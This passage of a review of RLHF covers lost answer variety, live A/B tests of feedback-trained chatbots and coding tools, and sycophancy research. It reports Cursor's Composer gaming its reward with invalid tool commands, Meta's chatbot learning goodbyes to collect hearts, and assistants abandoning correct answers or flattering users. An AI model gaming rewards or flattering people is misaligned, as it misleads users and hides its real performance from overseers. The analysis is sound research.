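Optimising the RLHF objective can make a model almost always give an answer that raters only slightly prefer. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Fully optimising the objective multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.41/β). The model then gives that answer 60% of the time if β is 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

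*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect for both RLHF and DPO. In its example, people like two synonyms about equally, but the model that best meets the training objective would use one of them nearly every time.

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, but real training may change them because an answer that is already more likely gets sampled and reinforced more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward therefore by itself tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, even with carefully tuned safeguards such as the KL penalty.

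Raters' preferences add to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfect reward model would reproduce this preference, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

Narrowing may also make a model harder to direct. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly took that side by default and became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side, while largely preserving the new default.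 The training was deliberately one-sided, so the study shows a possible effect of narrow feedback, but not how far it has affected any commercial chatbot.

### Where in training variety is lost

Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety through each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows averages over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

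| Model | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's SFT examples came from just two models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. DPO then had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost more variety at the DPO stage. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the model's earlier training, and a fall in variety after DPO doesn't show that preference training always causes most of the loss.

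Reinforcement learning alone preserved variety but left the model much less capable than Think. The versions trained this way solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety declined more steadily in the earlier OLMo 2 model, falling after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The small recovery in OLMo 3 Think therefore does not happen in every model. The reinforcement learning in both projects used verifiable rewards, so loss of variety is not unique to human feedback.

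Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show how diversity can collapse in training where a program checks the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Between the 5th and 20th rounds of training on the full set of problems, accuracy on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. But pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

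A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts is practically certain to yield a success in 256. More training on it can't raise pass@256, but can still concentrate probability on a few familiar methods. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. (Wrong answers carried a reward of −1, so the model could still learn from a complete failure.)

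### Counting only answers good enough to use

Some of the lost variety is harmless because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the fall remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on following precise instructions, 83% remained.

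Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that researchers should count variety only among outputs that are good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts, each specifying the input but leaving the program's purpose open. A program counted as usable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two usable programs counted as different if they gave different results on any of those inputs. One version of the measure is

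effective variety = number of different usable outputs / number of outputs sampled.

Suppose an untuned model writes 16 programs, of which 4 work, and all 4 are different. Its effective variety is 4/16, or 0.25. If 12 of a tuned model's 16 programs work, but those 12 include only 6 different programs, its effective variety is 6/16, or 0.375. The tuned model produces more different working programs even though it repeats itself more.

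Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models trained on preferences had more effective variety than base or SFT models because they produced many more usable programs, even though those programs were less varied when considered alone. Preference training also increased effective variety on 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

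The two ways of measuring variety suit different uses. Someone who asks for ten story ideas and reads them all benefits from effective variety, because bad ideas waste their time. A developer who can generate thousands of programs and automatically discard the broken ones may do better with the less reliable but more varied model. If a million people each ask for one story, every story may be good, but many readers may get much the same one. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the tuned models' 16 stories for each prompt contained the equivalent of only 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

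Developers can also reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They had a model write eight answers to each prompt and multiplied each answer's reward by the share of the other seven that differed from it in meaning. An answer that matched three of the others kept 4/7 of its reward.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Different answers per prompt | Win rate, corrected for length |
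|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Reward for quality and variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |

GPT-4o judged the win rates. The model being trained had already been through Meta's own tuning, and rewarding quality alone removed more than half of its remaining variety. Rewarding both quality and variety preserved the variety and produced better answers. Li and colleagues think the variety helped the model explore during training and so find better answers. They also asked a 70-billion-parameter model four times to name one shop to try first for a leather wallet. Before the training it answered Amazon every time, and afterwards it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

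## User satisfaction: what tests on real users measured

AWS's third claim, that RLHF makes users more satisfied, needs evidence from people who use a product for their own purposes. Companies gather it with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour should come from the version, not from who chose it. Several companies have published such tests of models trained on feedback, recording users' reactions, how much people used the product and whether they came back. None of the companies reported asking users afterwards whether the model had helped.

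### Five measures of satisfaction

| Measure | What researchers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approval | A paid judge's choice between answers | The judge had no need for the answer |
| Reaction | A heart, a thumbs up, a star rating, an accepted suggestion | Few users react, and they react to some kinds of reply more than others |
| Engagement | How often and how long people use the product | Confusion and habit also keep people talking |
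| Retention | Whether people return days or weeks later | People may return because they have no better option |
| Considered satisfaction | A user's own verdict after acting on the answer | It is slow and expensive to collect |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a tap dripping. A wrong answer may lead to six more messages, which counts as higher engagement, while a correct answer may end the conversation after one message and get no reaction. With a companion chatbot, a long conversation is better evidence of satisfaction because the user came for conversation, although people also spend time on things they later regret.

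### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that Chai had fine-tuned on novels. Chai used best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot generated four replies to each message and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest, so the study tests a learned reward without reinforcement learning.

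In the longest test, Chai gave three separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models and compared them over 30 days with a group whose chatbot had no reward model. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to regenerate it, and the third whether the user would do both.

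| Reward model favours replies that users | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Don't regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Continue from and don't regenerate | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users didn't regenerate raised retention twice as much, though it hardly lengthened conversations. The gap between the two retention figures is well above the stated margins of error, about 4.5 points on each. Chai normally tested retention only when a reward model had set a new record for conversation length, so its usual rule would have excluded the second model.

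The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, although the study's abstract says that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%.

Star ratings were less useful as a reward, partly because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length, but one that predicted three stars or more increased it by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones. This fits the guess, made in the dispute over ChatGPT, that human feedback helps most by reducing terrible answers.

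Irvine and colleagues also deliberately slowed the chatbot. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. A faster model can therefore raise engagement even if its replies are no better, which matters for later tests in which speed also changed.

Chai's study, the oldest of these, comes closest to isolating the value of feedback, because every group talked to the same language model and only the reward model differed. The gains may be smaller for a modern chatbot, whose replies leave less to fix. Chai's next study, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), cautions that retention may not match what developers care about, and adds a measure of the average time each visitor spends. But time spent, like retention, is a measure of behaviour and doesn't show whether users thought the time worthwhile.

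### Training for hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not want what users want, so they trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They trained the model on a million replies, selected so that a tenth had hearts.

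The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They shared the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, learned from annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. The team used rejection sampling, with four replies to each prompt and a KL penalty. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

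| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). The larger gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, and one user can give many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater, and the smaller gain might not be statistically significant in a test that grouped prompts by user.

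The comparison version had also learned from human preferences, so the experiment measured what users' reactions add to annotators' judgements. It did not compare RLHF with SFT alone.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because a reward score has no natural zero. It is clearer to convert the scores into predicted preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the score falls by 0.25, from 1.53 to 1.28, the helpfulness reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but annotators' and users' preferences now favoured different changes to the model.

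The replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Users gave more hearts mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the extra hearts are not evidence that people got better information.

Training on hearts also taught the model to end conversations by saying goodbye, which would lower engagement. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version that gave hearts the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up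 questions as the original.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, those whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but people who already liked the chatbot may still have been more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

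Even if hearts did cause people to return, the experiment added too few of them to have more than a tiny effect. The larger weight raised the share of messages with hearts by 0.028 percentage points, compared with the 10 points in the regression. At the regression's rate, that would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The study doesn't report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates.

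Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when each version went live. Developers can evidently predict a user reaction and train for it, but this result doesn't show whether the reaction is worth training for.

### Engagement across fifteen versions

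Meta's other study covers chatbots that play characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind them, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The team tested each deployed version for seven days against the one already in use, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It reported two measures of engagement:

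breadth = average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active

depth = total use / number of users who were active at all

Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never used the product. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. If a better version keeps all of them and attracts another 10 people who send 5 messages each, depth falls to 1,050 / 60, or 17.5, although nobody is using the product less. A version that drove casual users away could also raise depth.

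Seven of the eight deployed versions raised both breadth, by up to 8.8%, and depth, by up to 19.4%. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth and raised depth by 11.2%. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 was the exception, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet on conversations from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the reward, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

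The focus on social chat also seems to have reduced accuracy. Version 7, the last before launch, scored 50.5% on the MATH test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general Llama 3 model of the same size. It scored 66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP, a coding test, and 79.5% against 83.6% on general knowledge. People chatting with a fictional character may not notice the lower accuracy. These scores predate the eight post-launch tests, so they can't show whether the later gains in engagement reduced accuracy further.

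Other changes probably made the characters better to talk to. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15. People who design a character presumably want it to stay in character and answer harmless questions, so these figures are better evidence of why users might be satisfied than the engagement totals are.

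### Why Meta's gains are not a measure of RLHF

Random assignment shows that a new version changed engagement, but not which part of the version was responsible. Between releases, Meta collected new conversations, trained new reward models, and repeated SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It also changed what annotators looked for and added features. Letting users ask for images in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, the model began to offer images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main reason breadth rose a further 2.1%. They also say that the long-term growth in engagement was not entirely due to changes in the model.

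The team ran two tests that each changed only one thing. The first trained the same starting model with either online DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method like the one used for OLMo. GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% more than online DPO did. The second compared prompts from recent conversations with prompts that users had sent to older versions. The recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% more and breadth by 1.6% more.

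Recent judgements also mattered. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted their choices in the next batch of live chats 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The next reward model, which was trained on that batch, was right 64.4% of the time. Either the annotators' tastes or the conversations had changed, and in both cases a reward model trained only once would soon have been out of date.

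Both experiments compare one form of preference training with another. Measuring the effect of RLHF would require a group of users whose model had SFT but no preference training, and neither experiment included one.

The reward in this project came mainly from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team had tried predicting signals from users, including hearts, thumbs up and whether someone sent another message within ten minutes, but decided not to use them directly in reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and saved it for the final answer. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare this with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Reactions were also more common for some uses than for others, so a reward model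 could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

A week is also a short test. People may use a chatbot more because its style is new, and the gain may fade once they are used to it. Chai's retention gain, by contrast, grew over the month.

### Live tests of coding tools

What programmers do with suggested code can be better evidence of satisfaction than a heart reaction. A programmer who keeps an edit in a project has usually had a chance to run it and see whether it works, so keeping it is closer to a considered judgment.

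Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses. Cursor turns the responses into rewards, retrains the model and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone might explain part of the improvement.

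Composer learned to earn reward without helping users. The training system initially discarded any attempt in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool such as a file reader, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

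Cursor had previously applied the method to Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions, which a count of accepted suggestions would not have measured.

A test on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had a less favourable result. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from a language model rather than from people. The first version replaced two of the three models Copilot had been using. It displayed suggestions 6.77% sooner, but did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or dismissed, or how regularly they used the tool.

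The next version also handled the third model's tasks and came with changes to the editor. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 10.06%, but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for testing many measures at once. In a separate test, the team kept the model fixed and only stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it. Dismissals fell by 22.40%. Because users respond to the whole product, a small change to the interface can have a larger effect than months of training.

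Google saw clearer gains from specialising a model for its own programmers. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the programmers accepted blocks of code from a fine-tuned Gemini at a rate 4.5% higher than from the standard model, and that the fine-tuned model's code survived at a rate 16.8% higher. The test measures the overall effect of fine-tuning the model on the company's work, and does not show that human preferences contributed.

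### When the majority and the average disagree

All these results are averages, and an average can rise while some users become worse off. Training on comparisons can even lower the average. Suppose 100 users would rate two answers to the same prompt like this, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 users | 6 | 5 |
| 40 users | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 4.4 | 6.6 |

If everyone chooses the answer they would rate higher, A wins 60% of comparisons, although B's average rating is 2.2 points higher. A comparison records that someone prefers A, but not how slight that preference is.

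Now suppose a model starts out giving each answer half the time, for an average rating of 5.5. As in the earlier example of a 60% preference, fully optimising the RLHF objective with β at 0.1 makes the model give A 98% of the time. Users become less satisfied on average, with the average rating dropping to 4.4. But the developer would see an improvement in a head-to-head test against the starting model, because the trained model would win about 55% of the time if identical answers count as half a win.

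The calculation treats a given rating, such as a 9, as the same level of satisfaction no matter who gave it. This assumption is debatable, but any claim that a model raised average satisfaction also depends on it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is and what they need. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

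They prove that a reward model with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This often gives the same order as average satisfaction, for example when people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. The two orders can differ when an answer matters a lot to a minority, as with the grant.

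More data doesn't solve this. If the 40 users in the example had instead rated A 4 and B 5, A would still win exactly 60% of comparisons, but it would now have the higher average, 5.2 against 5.0. Since the votes are identical in both cases, no method could tell from the votes alone which answer people like more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who always choose the answer they prefer. They also warn against simply giving strong feelings more weight, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

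Developers can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single number, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two points.

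### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

People don't always choose the answer they prefer, and this inconsistency can help vote totals reflect some of the strength of their preferences, because weak preferences produce more mixed votes. Suppose the users in the example follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each point of difference in rating counting as one unit of reward. The 60 who slightly prefer A choose it 73% of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer B choose it 99.9% of the time. A now wins only 44% of comparisons, so B, which has the higher average rating, comes out ahead.

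Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction can still be lost. They define distortion as the best average satisfaction any single model could achieve divided by the average that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. In the original example, always giving A when B was available would mean a ratio of 6.6 / 4.4, or 1.5. Their model puts each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a number b for how reliably people choose the answer they like more. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

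(b / 2) × (exp(b) + 1) / (exp(b) − 1),

however many users take part. If b is 1, choices are noisy and the limit is 1.08, so little need be lost. If b is 5, it is 2.5, and in the worst case users get 40% of the satisfaction they could have had.

When b is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about b, which is twice the minimum, even with no KL limit on how far the model may move. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with b. DPO has the same weakness because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Both methods fit one reward to everyone's choices, which Gölz and colleagues describe as aligning the model with a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain the data. Chatbot Arena raises the same concern because it also uses a single set of scores.

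An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical minimum. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. But it can't recover information that the votes don't contain, so it would also choose A in the example where everyone votes consistently and only two answers exist.

The researchers constructed these worst cases to find out what a method can guarantee. The cases don't show how much satisfaction any existing chatbot loses. Measuring that would require users with different needs to rate how much they care, and the published results of the live tests include no such ratings.

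### Different answers for different people

The limit on distortion applies to a model that treats everyone alike. If the chatbot in the example could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the 60 and B to the 40, for an average rating of 7.2, compared with at most 6.6 from any single answer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records who gave each judgement, so researchers can study differences between people that a pooled set of comparisons would hide. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from many countries and included samples chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States. They filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then rated replies in their own conversations. An anonymous identifier links each rating to the person's profile. The dataset concentrates on values and controversial topics, where people are most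 likely to disagree.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how a model could learn different answers for different groups from one comparison per user. This is difficult because groups overlap. A user may be a student, a parent and a beginner at programming, but can receive only one answer. Their algorithm learns a single policy, because training a separate model for every combination of groups would split the data too finely (20 groups allow over a million combinations). It guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular with any group than the answers its members receive. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but a group half the size needs about twice as many in total.

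They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the algorithm's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. That group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best single choice for its members would have given, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The method helps only if knowing a person's group helps predict what they want, and someone has to choose the groups in advance. A second experiment used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings, so the benefit for chatbot users is still untested.

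The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM matters more when a model learns from one person's ratings. Random errors partly cancel out in a large group, but a model tailored to an individual may have only a handful of ratings from that person.

Developers could also leave more of the choice to the user. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) compares building preferences into a model during training with applying them afterwards. In his analysis, RLHF makes users better off when their goals are stable and the reward matches them, but when goals differ or change, training towards one fixed balance of qualities makes the model less useful to people who want a different one. Dierking and colleagues saw a similar loss in the models they trained to favour one side of a cultural difference.

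Leaving the choice to users works only if they can say what they want and make good use of what they get. Gans shows that when this takes too much effort, building in a common preference can serve people better. Someone who wants only the temperature can ask for it in a few words, but a student can't ask about the Pell Grant without having heard of it.

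## Flattery and the difference between pleasing users and helping them

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a plan to leave a secure job and open a café. The chatbot calls the plan brave and well thought out, and the user gives it a thumbs up. The thumbs up is evidence of help only if the user wanted good advice more than approval and could tell whether the advice was good. If the user mainly wanted approval, the thumbs up rewarded flattery. Even a user who wanted a frank opinion may have mistaken flattery for one, and may not find out until the café is losing money.

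Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic in itself, since the café may be a good idea. People can also misjudge an answer without being flattered, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did when they accepted persuasive wrong answers.

### Agreement in the preference data

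Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four kinds of sycophancy:

- **Feedback:** praising a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it.
- **Giving in:** dropping a correct answer when the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
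- **Answer:** moving towards an answer that the user has tentatively suggested.
- **Mimicry:** repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as the work of Sylvia Plath.

All five assistants showed sycophancy. When the user objected, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 changed its answer least often, but still did so on 32% of questions. All five were trained with human feedback, so these tests alone can't show whether the feedback caused the sycophancy.

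The team therefore examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistant to be helpful. GPT-4 labelled which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's stated beliefs and so on, for 23 qualities in all. The team then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that quality in raters' choices. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

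Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single quality changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, so they would choose an answer that differed from its rival only in agreeing with the user at most about 56% of the time. As in the earlier example of a 60% preference, fully optimising the RLHF objective with β at 0.1 would magnify this edge. With a 56% preference, the model's chance of giving the agreeable answer rather than its rival would rise from 50% to 92%. The two answers would usually differ in other ways too, including truthfulness.

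### Persuasive errors against plain corrections

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They had a model write the most convincing argument it could for each misconception, and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored this argument above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. But the argument was a full paragraph and the correction a single sentence, so the result may partly reflect a preference for detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it above the argument, though on the hardest misconceptions the argument still scored higher 45% of the time.

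Crowd workers (five per pair) also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. By design, they did not share the user's belief, and the instructions barred them from looking anything up, so their mistakes had more to do with not knowing the facts than with enjoying agreement.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. In an older model trained with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Some sycophancy was there before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. A reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, though, and this one did not. (Claude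 2's reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.)

### When optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training should make sycophancy worse. Their argument starts from a user who has stated a false belief:

1. Sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the probability that the model agrees.
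2. As before, ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r / β) and rescales.
3. Let M(agree) be the average multiplier among agreeing answers, weighted by how likely the starting model is to give them, and M(correct) the same average among corrections.
4. After training, the probability of agreeing is p × M(agree) / (p × M(agree) + (1 − p) × M(correct)).

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when M(agree) is greater than M(correct). If the model almost never agrees to begin with, moderate optimisation changes little.

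Because the multiplier is exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every correction has a reward of 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are clumsy and have a reward of 0, but the other tenth are so charming that they have a reward of 3. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, but the effect of training depends on β:

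| β | M(agree) | M(correct) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 71% |

Gentle optimisation against a reward model makes this model less sycophantic, but stronger optimisation against the same reward model makes it much more sycophantic. Effects like this may partly explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

When optimisation is weak, its effect on sycophancy depends only on average rewards, which can be traced back to how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correction. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, weak optimisation increases sycophancy when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs, are positive.

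Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of choosing it are negative. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%, so training on these scores could reinforce the user's mistake in those cases. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

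The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β × log(M(agree) / M(correct)),

or zero if the result is negative. In the example with β at 0.5, λ is 0.86, which brings agreement back from 71% to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the model ordinary RLHF would produce.

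They did not train a model with this penalty, although Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. To use it, developers need to know which beliefs are false and reliably recognise agreement, including when an answer endorses a belief only by omission. A model trained against a faulty detector could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

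### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

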